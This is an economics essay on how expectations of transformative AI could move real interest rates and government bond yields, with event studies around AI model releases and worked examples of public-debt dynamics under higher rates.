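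In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines the Golden Horde, a successor state of Genghis Khan's empire, as a society whose only good is horses. Its economists would probably find that extra consumption soon adds little. That would be true of horses but not of wealth in general, because people later invented other things to spend money on. According to the abstract of a paper by Trammell, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), people may save a lot even though extra spending loses value quickly within any one year, because they expect better uses for the money later.

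Better versions of existing goods are not enough to keep safe rates from rising. If every television becomes twice as good at the same price, a dollar buys twice as much, but the viewer values each extra unit less. These effects cancel when θ is 1, and when θ is higher, the future dollar is worth less than before. By contrast, in the asset-pricing model of Scanlon (2019), *New goods and asset prices*, growth in entirely new groups of products that meet new wants raises the value of future money and lowers the safe rate, while fluctuations in brands and quality make shares riskier and raise the equity premium.

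If new goods raise the value of a dollar by n percent a year at a given level of spending, the rate in the formula falls by n points. If growth rose from 2 to 10 percent with θ at 1, n would have to be 8 to keep the rate from rising, and the value of a dollar would double about every nine years.

New goods have historically "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in the value of extra money, according to a reader's comment on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*. The half-point link that Chow and colleagues found between growth forecasts and real rates supports this, since the countries they studied were getting new goods throughout. Decker's objection therefore reduces the expected rise in rates, but reversing it would require AI to bring more new goods for each point of growth than past technology did, which is a lot to ask. The same reader accepted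 that longer life might be an exception. If money could buy extra healthy decades in 2050, a saver might well want more of it then.

### Why Maresca's two models disagree

In Maresca's 2025 model, households race to own AI, and one-year rates are 10 to 16 percent. In both this model and his 2026 one, households fear that income from work will shift to the owners of AI. In the 2025 model every household can respond by buying capital, but in the 2026 model wage earners can buy only bonds.

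Capital therefore returns less than bonds in the race, but shares return over 20 percentage points more than bonds when workers are shut out.

Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Real countries have both kinds of household, and the safe rate depends on how much money each kind moves. Neither model comes with a probability, so we have no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between them.

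### Facts to check in a given country

Most of the assumptions that separate these models concern things an assessor can observe, at least roughly.

| Fact | Points to low safe rates | Points to higher safe rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI capital | A small group owns it, often through private firms | Pension and index funds hold it for most households |
| Typical wages | Falling, or workers expect them to fall | Rising with productivity |
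| Saving by wage earners | Rising, mostly into deposits and government bonds | Falling, or moving into shares |
| Expected return on shares minus bond yields | Widening | Narrowing |
| Stage of AI investment | Mostly complete | Still surging |

The last row comes from Caballero's model, and for now it points to upward pressure on rates. *How is AI influencing interest rates* (Horwich, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August, finds that spending on data centres is pushing rates up and that weaker investment in housing is offsetting it. A flat interest rate in these conditions is poor evidence for any of the low-rate models, since rates could rise if housing recovers.

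The gap between the expected returns on shares and bonds is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the return that investors expect on shares. A common proxy is company earnings divided by share prices, minus the real yield on bonds. If a market trades at 25 times earnings, its earnings yield is 4 percent, so when inflation-linked bonds yield 2 percent, the estimated gap is 2 percentage points. But when investors expect profits to grow faster, share prices rise and this measure shrinks, even if the return they expect has not changed.

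Fear of displacement can also raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board generated with AI, models investors who buy shares in listed AI companies as insurance against losing out to the technology. They pay extra for these shares because they cannot buy the privately held AI capital that would protect them better. High AI share prices may therefore reflect fear as well as optimism, so returns on shares outside AI are probably a better guide.

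Falling nominal yields can also mislead, because lower inflation would reduce them without necessarily reducing real rates. US policymakers Stephen Miran and Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, argue that AI will lower production costs and therefore inflation, a view that Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) contrast with Michael Barr's case for a higher neutral rate. If lower inflation came as a surprise, it would increase the real burden of a government's existing debt, because the sums owed are fixed in nominal terms. However, Warsh expects AI investment to raise measured prices over the next year, according to Blockworks.

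### Low interest costs and a smaller wage-tax base

A low safe rate would help governments, but in several of these models it comes with a fall in wage income, which most countries tax more heavily than profits. Suppose wages are 60 percent of GDP and are taxed at 40 percent, while the rest of GDP is taxed at 15 percent. Government revenue is then 30 percent of GDP. If AI cuts the wage share to 45 percent and tax rates stay the same, revenue falls by 3.75 percentage points, to 26.25 percent of GDP.

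If a government owes 100 percent of GDP and real rates fall by 2 points, it eventually saves 2 percent of GDP a year in interest. But if it refinances a tenth of its debt each year, it saves only 0.2 percent of GDP in the first year, while its wage tax revenue falls as fast as the wage share does.

The effect on public debt depends on growth. With Maresca's growth rate of 11 percent and a safe rate near zero, a state with that much debt could run a primary deficit of almost 10 percent of GDP and keep its debt ratio steady, so the lost wage taxes would hardly matter. With a zero rate and growth of 2 percent, it could run a primary deficit of only about 2 percent of GDP without raising the ratio. If its primary budget was balanced before the wage share fell, its debt ratio would then rise by about 1.8 percentage points a year.

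This decline is slow, and lenders might tolerate it for a long time. A budget test that covers only rises in real rates would miss it, so an assessor should add a case in which rates stay flat or fall by a point or two while the wage share falls by ten or fifteen points. Low rates in that case also depend on workers saving because they fear losing their income. If the government eased that fear by guaranteeing the incomes of people displaced by AI, it would have to spend more, and people would save less of the money it needs to borrow.

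## Reading bond yields for the effect of AI

Whether AI raises or lowers safe interest rates in a model depends on what the model assumes about savers, so this section looks at how government bond yields have moved. Yields move for many reasons at once, and an assessor has to separate a yield into its components before attributing a change to AI.

### The parts of a yield

A ten-year yield is roughly the sum of the average short-term real rate that investors expect over the decade, the inflation they expect, and a term premium. The term premium is the extra yield they require to hold one long bond instead of a series of short ones.

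Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds shows how much of a yield compensates investors for inflation. On 3 December 2026, the ordinary ten-year US government bond (Treasury) yielded 5.07 percent and the inflation-linked one 2.93 percent, according to Yicai's Chinese market report *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). The gap of about 2.1 points covers the inflation investors expect and the risk that it will be higher.

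The remaining 2.93 percent combines expected short-term real rates with a term premium, and no bond's yield shows the two separately. Investors could expect short-term real rates to average 2.9 percent and ask for no term premium, or expect 1.9 percent and ask for a premium of one percentage point. Economists estimate the split with statistical models, and the estimates often differ.

Comparing the yields of bonds of different lengths shows when investors expect rates to be high. The thirty-year linked bond yielded 3.31 percent on the same day. If the rate is 2.93 percent for the first ten years, it must be about 3.5 percent for the next twenty, which economists call a forward rate. With impatience at 1 percent and θ at 1, this real forward rate means that lenders expect growth of about 2.5 percent a year from 2036 to 2056. If one percentage point of it is term premium, they expect only 1.5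 percent. The uncertainty about the term premium is as large as the difference in growth between a sluggish economy and a modest AI boom.

The usual explanations for a rise in yields act on different parts:

| Cause | Expected short-term real rates | Expected inflation | Term premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting growth from AI | Higher, mostly in later years | Little change, or lower | Little change |
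| The boom in building data centres | Higher for a few years | Higher | Little change |
| Sales of long bonds by AI firms | Little change | Little change | Higher |
| Large government deficits | Somewhat higher | Higher if lenders fear that inflation will erode the debt | Higher |
| A jump in oil prices | Higher if the central bank raises rates | Higher | Perhaps higher |

The formula that links growth to interest rates covers only the first row. A government pays the whole yield whatever the cause, but only the cause in the first row comes with a lasting rise in the tax base.

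### Yields around the release of AI models

Other news also moves bond yields on any given day, so Andrews and Farboodi average over many AI model releases. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation. The fall began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

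The two economists then sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier.

Bond yields move a lot, so a fall across 30 release dates could be luck. In one test, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and counted how often the random dates produced a move as large. This test assumes that labs pick their release dates independently, which they may not do. A second test therefore kept the real release dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds.

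| Test and period around each release | All 30 releases | 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 13 that moved them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days either side | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Random dates, 30 days either side | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Shifted yields, 15 days either side | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Shifted yields, 30 days either side | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Over the shorter period, yields also fell more when forecasters brought their predicted dates for general AI forward by more. The correlation for ten-year linked bonds was 0.61, but over the longer period it dropped to about 0.2 and could easily be due to chance.

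This is good evidence that yields moved around these releases, but weaker evidence that the move lasted. No single release drives the result, not even the two on 14 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but dropping certain sets of two or three removes its statistical significance. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so an average trading day that year is within 30 days of about four releases, and the estimate assumes that their effects add up.

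Andrews and Farboodi also asked what lenders would have to believe for yields to fall this much. In a simple model with θ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. A lower probability of extremes can't fully explain the fall in yields. Money is worth nothing to a bondholder after either extreme, so a change in that probability should move the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds by the same proportion. Instead, long ordinary bonds rose more in price than linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

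Added together, these effects are implausibly large. Thirty releases would have cut long-run growth expectations by about 1.5 percentage points and distant real rates by nearly 3 points. But the thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.75 percent in March 2026, so other news would have had to push it up by around four points. Andrews and Farboodi also call the model's assumptions implausible and look for alternatives.

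In two of the alternatives, AI advances lead people to put more money into safe assets. Maresca attributes this to worried wage earners and Caballero to wealthy savers. In a third, proposed by Kung, Lustig and Paron, good AI news makes US debt safer by improving the expected budget, though the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases. Under all three, yields can fall while growth prospects improve.

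None of them explains why yields failed to rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really disappointing. Metaculus also asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023. The forecast was above 95 percent after that, so it is little help in judging later releases.

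### Open and closed models

The four laboratories in that sample keep their best models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

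Open models usually perform somewhat worse, and Chinese laboratories release many of them. Björkegren checked whether model quality, distance from the best model at the time, changes in Metaculus forecasts or Chinese origin could explain the difference, but none did consistently.

The fall in yields around closed releases is better supported than the rise around open ones. The rise is harder to distinguish from the general trend, and on inflation-linked bonds it shrinks to 7 to 9 basis points, which could fairly easily be due to chance. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around releases that moved forecasts earlier, though with less statistical confidence.

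If the difference is real, investment could explain it. Björkegren suggests, as one possibility among several, that open models let many more firms build their own AI systems, and those firms may need to borrow. For a finance ministry, the pooled figure matters most, because it implies that AI releases as a whole have so far had little effect on the government's borrowing costs.

### The rise in yields during 2026

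*Rates* (2025), an October 2025 note from the Dutch bank ING, predicted that the ten-year Treasury yield might soon dip below 4 percent and would later settle between 4.25 and 4.5 percent. Instead, it climbed far higher. Ma (2026), in *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, dates the climb from the start of the Iran war in late February 2026, which raised oil prices and led investors to expect the US Federal Reserve to raise rates. The ten-year yield rose by more than 100 basis points, reaching 5.34 percent around 1 October, the highest since 2002. The thirty-year yield reached 5.69 percent.

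Real yields rose as well. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in mid-August that the US thirty-year real yield was about 3 percent, close to an 18-year high, and that British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade. Inflation expectations were broadly steady by then, so real yields accounted for most of the rise in nominal yields.

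Ordinary yields have fallen since the October peak. On 3 December the ten-year yield was 5.07 percent and the thirty-year 5.42 percent. Mortgage News Daily's *Was it Data or Stocks?* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell just over seven more basis points on 4 December, after weak job figures. But the ten-year real yield, which is the part the AI argument concerns, was about 2.9 percent at the October peak and 2.93 percent on 3 December. It has not come down, so almost all of the fall in ordinary yields came from the inflation part.

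The two-year linked bond helps narrow the causes. It yielded 2.81 percent on 3 December, only slightly less than the ten-year. A two-year bond carries little term premium, so its yield mostly reflects the short-term real rates investors expect over the next two years. If lenders were mainly pricing in a distant AI boom, long real yields would have risen far above short ones, as they do in the model by Chow and colleagues. The high two-year yield suggests instead that the central bank is fighting inflation in an already overheating economy.

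AI may be part of the reason the economy is hot. ING (2026) estimates that AI accounts for about a third of US growth this year, mostly through spending on data centres and power and through shareholders' gains.

### How much AI firms' borrowing adds

The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that ING's strategists attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long yields to AI and most of the rest to inflation and deficits. They attribute about 70 percent of AI's share to expectations of higher productivity and 25 percent to AI firms' bond sales. If yields rose by one point, about 20 basis points would come from AI, including 14 from expected productivity and 5 from bond sales. Nobody can observe expected productivity directly, so the split depends on the strategists' judgement.

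The borrowing is easier to measure. According to Robertson, the largest AI companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. At that pace, they would sell roughly $350 billion over the full year.

A long bond puts more strain on the market than a short one, because its price falls further when yields rise. At a yield of 5 percent, a one-point rise costs the holder of a thirty-year bond about twice as much as the holder of a ten-year bond. Analysts therefore convert bond sales into ten-year equivalents. In February, *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, estimated that AI firms would sell about $300 billion of highly rated bonds in 2026, equal to as much as $360 billion in ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of the supply from the US Treasury.

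The three economists, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describe two further routes. Private lenders usually charge a floating rate, which changes with the market, but the owner of a data centre wants to know its costs for many years, so it can sign a swap, paying a bank a fixed rate and receiving a floating one. Somebody else must then take on the risk of a long fixed rate, just as if the owner had sold a long bond. Market participants told the economists that such swaps may have been worth $50 billion or more in ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. AI firms may also crowd banks out of the corporate bond market. Banks normally swap their fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt, which adds little long-term risk, so an AI firm that takes a bank's place adds more.

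Comparing Treasury yields with swap rates can distinguish these routes from government borrowing. Heavy sales of Treasuries should raise Treasury yields relative to swap rates, while heavy use of swaps by data-centre owners should raise swap rates relative to Treasury yields. De Vere and his co-authors found that the gap between thirty-year and ten-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium, which suggests that investors have more long-term debt to absorb. The gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive to the premium on two of three measures, and slightly more sensitive on the third. This pattern is consistent with some AI borrowing, but the evidence is indirect and predates most of this year's rise.

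Ed Yardeni, a market analyst, made a stronger claim in August, reported in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026). He argued that investors were so keen on AI firms' bonds that those firms hardly had to raise the extra yield they paid over Treasuries. In his view, money went into corporate bonds instead of Treasuries, so the government had to pay more to borrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described much of the corporate borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expected such high returns from AI.

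This argument requires investors to see AI bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that the extra yield on many of these bonds has risen gradually since issuance accelerated in autumn 2025. As investors come to see the bonds as riskier, the bonds compete less directly with government debt, and the firms pay more of the cost. Banks may also be near the limit of what they can lend to a handful of companies. PIMCO likewise finds the effect of AI mainly in the long bonds of the companies that run the largest data centres, and attributes the rise in Treasury yields since late February mostly to changed expectations of central bank policy. MSCI adds that the quantity of AI debt could still raise yields generally.

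The evidence supports a small effect of AI borrowing on bond yields. This borrowing equals an eighth of the Treasury's debt supply, which is enough to matter, but each dollar would have to raise yields far more than a dollar of government debt to explain most of a one-percentage-point rise.

### The case for blaming deficits

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, says he thinks lenders are demanding higher yields because of the US government's debt. He uses the national accounts, in which every dollar one group borrows is a dollar another group lends. Households and companies usually save more than they invest, the government borrows, and foreigners lend the rest. In the technology boom of the early 2000s, nonfinancial companies switched from saving to borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing matched the country's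 entire annual borrowing from abroad. During the AI buildout, these companies were still net savers in the first quarter of 2026, while the government was borrowing heavily.

Those figures stop at the end of March, a month or so after yields began to climb, and AI firms' bond sales have grown quickly since. They also describe levels, whereas the dispute is about a change. A corporate sector whose net saving falls from 3 percent of GDP to 1 percent is still a net saver, but it lends 2 percent of GDP less than before. The argument about deficits also confuses levels with changes. The federal deficit was already $1.78 trillion in fiscal 2025 and rose to $1.99 trillion in 2026, as Ma reports. That increase of about $210 billion compares with an expected increase of about $250 billion in AI firms' bond sales. Both increases are small beside a total federal debt of about $40 trillion, which includes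 what the government owes to its own trust funds. If deficits drove the rise in yields, they did so because lenders changed their expectations for the years ahead.

The accounts also cannot rule out ING's main channel, in which yields rise because investors expect AI to raise productivity. This can happen even if no company borrows more.

Brooks has better evidence in the timing of rate expectations. *Q&A on the Global Bond Market Sell-Off* (Brooks, 2026) reports that thirty-year yields were rising in August even as investors came to expect lower rates from the Federal Reserve. This suggests a rise in the term premium or in expected rates in the distant future, and makes an ordinary story about inflation and central banks less convincing for that month. PIMCO's account of policy expectations covers the whole period since late February, so both may be right about the months they describe.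 But a higher term premium does not show which borrower is responsible, since AI firms' long bonds raise it too.

### The November sell-off as an experiment

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the first week of November 2026, after the US midterm elections made investors fear tighter rules on data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, calls this a "natural experiment". He reasons that if AI had been pushing yields up, the sell-off should have brought them down. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the 10y10y forward rate, the rate implied for a ten-year loan starting ten years from now, did not. Brooks concludes that long-term yields are high because of fiscal stress.

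Brooks also cites the bond market's reaction on 6 November, when official figures showed 165,000 new jobs against a forecast of 70,000. The two-year yield rose by five basis points, more than would be expected from past surprises of that size. He argues that this would be odd if American growth depended on AI, since investors had just become gloomier about AI. But this is a single observation, and past reactions to job figures vary a good deal.

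That week was not a clean test of how the outlook for AI affects yields, because it also brought an election, which can change what investors expect of taxes and spending, and a strong jobs report, which tends to raise yields. One reader of Brooks's post objected that AI share prices had fallen but AI borrowing had not, so competition for lenders' money had not eased. Another suggested that people who sold shares put the money in short-term government debt, which would lower short-term yields but not long-term ones.

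Using the 10y10y rate causes a deeper problem. Tighter rules on data centres would slow construction over the next few years, which should lower interest rates over those years. They should have much less effect on rates between 2036 and 2046, the period the 10y10y rate covers. If the building boom had been holding yields up, we would therefore expect two-year and ten-year yields to fall and the 10y10y rate to stay steady. The result does count against the idea that investors had priced a great deal of AI growth into the distant future, but only if the sell-off changed their view of that future.

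Bond yields moved differently in an earlier scare. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) describes investors worrying on 15 October about whether data centres could pay their debts. Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points that day and the thirty-year by 10, although two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Those moves imply that the forward rate for years 11 to 30, which held steady in November, fell by about 10 basis points.

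October was the better test of AI borrowing, because the shock hit AI debt directly and other news that day should have raised yields. But this was only one day, and frightened investors often buy Treasuries for safety, whatever the cause. Mortgage News Daily found that the ten-year yield also moved closely with technology shares through most of the first week of December, which fits both safety-seeking and changing expectations of growth. Together, these episodes make it hard to argue that AI has no effect on long yields, but deficits could still explain much more of the rise than AI does.

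### Falls around releases and a rise over the year

Yields can fall around AI releases and still rise over a year in which AI is booming. Part of the explanation is that Andrews and Farboodi studied releases only through December 2025, before the Iran war and most of this year's AI bond sales.

Model releases are also only one kind of AI news. PIMCO, whose own event studies also found that long-dated yields tended to fall, notes that investors price in a new model beforehand, so yields on the day respond only to the surprise. Investors learn about spending plans at other times, from company earnings reports and bond sales. Andrews and Farboodi deliberately avoided earnings days because they wanted news about the technology, not company finances. Their method would therefore miss most of the upward pressure from AI investment. Researchers could apply the same tests to the dates on which companies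 announce AI spending or sell bonds. If yields rose around those dates, the case that AI borrowing pushes yields up would be much stronger.

The two kinds of news may also move yields in opposite directions. The BIS separates AI's effect on demand, which is already large and visible, from its effect on productivity, whose size and timing remain uncertain. Construction raises yields while it lasts. A more capable model may mainly make workers worry about their jobs and shareholders feel richer, and both groups may then buy more bonds. If so, a government faces upward pressure on yields now that could weaken once construction slows, and faster growth may not follow.

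ING estimates that AI has added around 0.2 percentage points to current yields. A forecaster who adds the full rise expected from transformative AI to today's rates would therefore double-count at most a few tenths of a point, far less than the uncertainty about how much further rates might rise.

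## Calculating what higher rates do to public debt

Whatever makes interest rates rise, the same equation gives the effect on public debt:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r)/(1 + g) + primary deficit

Here r is the real effective interest rate, g is real growth, and the primary deficit is a percentage of GDP. If a government owes 100 percent of GDP, pays 4 percent real interest and runs a primary deficit of 1 percent of GDP while the economy grows by 2 percent in real terms, it will owe about 103 percent of GDP a year later. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Putting US Fiscal Policy on a Sustainable Path*, use a version of this equation and call it approximate because it omits some of the government's financial transactions.

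To find the primary balance that holds the ratio steady, set the two ratios equal and rearrange:

primary surplus needed = debt ratio × (r − g)/(1 + g)

The government in the example needs a primary surplus of about 2 percent of GDP to keep its debt ratio steady. If r were two points below g, it could keep the ratio steady while running a primary deficit of about 2 percent. A deficit of 3 percent would raise the ratio, but only to roughly 150 percent of GDP, where the two-point gap would offset the deficit. When r is above g, the ratio has no such limit, and once it starts to rise, it rises faster and faster.

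### When interest rates were below growth

Before adjusting for inflation, ten-year US government bonds paid 5.6 percent a year on average between 1950 and 2018, while the economy grew by 6.3 percent a year. Blanchard (2019), in *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates*, concluded that if the future resembled the past, the US government could probably issue debt without ever raising taxes to pay for it.

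Blanchard called that condition "admittedly a big if". His test took the actual debt in each year since 1950 and also assumed that the government balanced its primary budget from then on. The debt ratio eventually fell from every starting year, although the high rates of the 1980s pushed it up for a while.

The US government has not balanced its primary budget. According to Dynan and Elmendorf, the average interest rate on federal debt was 0.4 points below economic growth from 1962 to 2007, and the primary deficit averaged 0.1 percent of GDP. From 2008 to 2024 the rate was further below growth, by 1.8 points, but primary deficits averaged 4.6 percent of GDP and debt rose from 35 to 98 percent of GDP.

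The favourable gap between growth and interest rates is now also closing. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, report that the average ten-year yield in the G7 economies rose by more than a percentage point between February and September. They expect governments' average interest cost to reach 3.7 percent by 2031, up from 2.3 percent in 2021. Brookings finds that the average rate on US debt overtakes growth in 2031 in CBO's 2026 projections, compared with 2046 in the projections from a year earlier. Ma (2026), in *Treasury yields are already blowing up the CBO’s long-term forecasts*, reports that yields had passed CBO's forecasts by September, so the rate may overtake growth before 2031.

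### What faster growth does to the gap

Without uncertainty or extinction risk, the formula for interest rates is r = ρ + θg, where ρ is impatience and θ is the curvature of utility. Subtracting g from both sides gives the long-run gap:

r − g = ρ + (θ − 1)g

If θ is 1, an AI boom doesn't change the gap between interest rates and growth. If θ is higher, interest rates rise by more than growth does, so faster growth makes debt harder to sustain. The table assumes impatience of 1 percent and debt of 100 percent of GDP.

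| θ | Gap at 2% growth (points) | Gap at 10% growth (points) | Primary balance that holds debt steady at 10% growth (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −4 | deficit of 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | surplus of 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | surplus of 10.0 |

A surplus of 10 percent of GDP is more than the US government collects in income tax, about 8.6 percent of GDP by Brookings' figures. So a country could grow five times as fast and still be less able to carry its debt.

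The formula is more useful for estimating changes in the gap between r and g than for estimating its present level. At θ = 1 it puts r a point above g, but the actual US rate is below growth, partly because investors accept a low return on an asset they consider safe. An assessor can instead start from the country's current gap and add (θ − 1) points for each extra point of growth.

This matters for Bessent's claim at a Group of 20 meeting that the United States can grow out of its debt. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*, the host Rebecca Patterson tests the claim by assuming a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, a real interest rate of 1.4 percent and growth of 2 percent. She finds that growth would have to double to hold the debt ratio steady for a decade. The debt equation gives a required growth rate of 4.1 percent, in line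 with her answer. Her guest Natasha Sarin, of the Yale Budget Lab, says economists' moderate forecast is that AI will lift productivity growth to about 2.5 percent a year, from 1.8 percent over the past decade, which would not be nearly enough.

Patterson's calculation also keeps the real rate at 1.4 percent while growth doubles. Suppose instead that the real rate rises by θ points for each additional point of growth. If θ is 0.5, close to the average link that Chow and colleagues found between growth forecasts and real rates, growth has to reach about 6.3 percent to stop the debt ratio from rising. If θ is 1, no rate of growth is enough, because growth always stays 0.6 points above the real rate, and with the same deficit the debt ratio would climb towards 440 percent of GDP. These are long-run results, though, and for the first several years a government still pays the old rate on most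 of its debt.

### Why long-dated debt delays the damage

Suppose a government refinances a fifth of its debt each year, and market rates jump from 2 to 5 percent and stay there. In the first year a fifth of the debt pays 5 percent and the rest pays 2, so the effective rate, the average across all the debt, is 2.6 percent. Each year after that, the gap between the effective rate and the market rate shrinks by a fifth. Half of the original gap is gone in about three years. For a government that refinances a tenth of its debt each year, this takes between six and seven years.

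To account for the maturity of public debt, Blanchard blended the one-year and ten-year market rates, with weights set by the debt's average maturity. At an average of five years, the US figure in 2018, the one-year rate gets a weight of five-ninths. This shortcut suits long historical series, but it would overstate the government's interest costs in a sudden shock because the blended rate moves as soon as market rates do.

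Long bonds usually cost more than short ones, which limits how far a government should lengthen its debt. *Long-Run Sovereign Debt Composition* (2026) gives an example in which shifting towards long bonds lifts the average cost of the debt above the growth rate, so that interest alone starts to raise debt relative to GDP. It also finds that, at a given average cost below the growth rate, a portfolio with more debt to refinance each year is closer to that threshold.

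Governments also change the maturity of their debt, often in ways that expose their budgets to higher rates sooner. Endo, Raghavan and Zanotti (2026) find in *The Treasury Maturity Rule* that the US Treasury systematically shortens its debt when its borrowing needs rise or the economy weakens. The IMF reports that the United States has come to rely more on short-term debt over the past decade, and estimates that this makes the US debt ratio more sensitive to changes in central bank policy. An assessor who assumes that the United States refinances a constant share of its debt will therefore probably underestimate how fast a rate shock affects the budget.

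### A five-year wait for growth

The next example combines the debt equation with this slow rise in the effective rate. A government owes 100 percent of GDP, runs a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP and refinances a fifth of its debt each year. Its real interest rate and growth rate both start at 2 percent. Lenders then come to expect an AI boom, and the market real rate jumps to 5 percent. Growth stays at 2 percent in one case and rises to 5 percent from year six in the other.

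| Year | Effective real rate after the shock (%) | Debt ratio, no shock | Debt ratio, shock and no extra growth | Debt ratio, shock and 5% growth from year six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 102.6 | 103.2 | 103.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 105.2 | 106.9 | 106.9 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 107.8 | 111.0 | 111.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 110.4 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 113.0 | 120.4 | 120.4 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 115.6 | 125.6 | 122.1 |
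| 7 | 4.4 | 118.2 | 131.2 | 124.0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 120.8 | 137.0 | 126.0 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 123.4 | 143.1 | 128.1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 126.0 | 149.4 | 130.3 |

The shock adds only 0.6 points to the debt ratio in the first year, but 7 points by the fifth and 23 by the tenth. If the boom comes in year six, the ratio in year ten is about 4 points higher than it would be without AI. It is still rising by more than 2 points a year, because growth of 5 percent roughly offsets interest near 5 percent and the primary deficit keeps adding to the debt.

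The columns slightly understate the effect of higher rates because they spread the old rates over new borrowing as well as old debt. Charging the full 5 percent on every new bond would add about 2 points to the 149.

The simple equation comes close to official estimates. Brookings reports CBO's finding that rates 0.1 points above forecast for ten years would raise the US debt ratio by 0.8 points, almost exactly what the example implies. For a larger increase, *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports CBO's estimate that rates 1.5 points above its forecast from 2026 through 2036 would add $6 trillion to deficits. If nominal GDP grows by 4 percent a year, that is about 13 percent of GDP in 2036. The equation also gives 13 points after eleven years.

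The shock adds far more to debt over a generation. Ma (2026), in *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*, cites a CBO scenario in which interest rates one percentage point higher raise US debt to 222 percent of GDP by 2056, rather than 175 percent. Higher rates are only part of the US problem, though, as Brookings calculates that debt would still reach 152 percent of GDP if the government's average interest rate never rose above its 2027 level.

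An immediate jump to 5 percent is a harsh assumption. In the simplest version of the theory, short-term rates stay at 2 percent until the boom arrives. If this government sold only five-year bonds, it would pay 2 percent on those it sold in the first year, 2.6 percent in the second, and 5 percent only from the sixth. Its debt ratio would be about 116 percent after five years and 126 percent after ten, the same as with no boom. Low rates on the bonds still outstanding after the boom arrived would offset the extra interest it had paid before.

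So the wait is costly mainly if growth comes late, in other countries or not at all, or if something else raises rates early, such as an investment surge or the race to own AI that Maresca modelled. A country's position in the table depends less on how much growth lenders expect than on whether they are right.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the debt ratio after ten years.

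| Case | No shock | Shock, no extra growth | Shock, 5% growth from year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 126 | 149 | 130 |
| Refinances a tenth of its debt each year | 126 | 141 | 123 |
| Refinances three-tenths each year | 126 | 154 | 135 |
| Starts with debt of 50% of GDP | 76 | 89 | 78 |
| Starts with debt of 150% of GDP | 176 | 210 | 182 |

Japan refinances roughly 10 percent of its debt each year and Egypt a little under 30 percent. If a government refinances slowly, a boom that arrives in year six leaves it better off than no boom would, because it still pays the old 2 percent on much of its debt while the economy grows 5 percent a year. The owners of its old bonds bear the cost.

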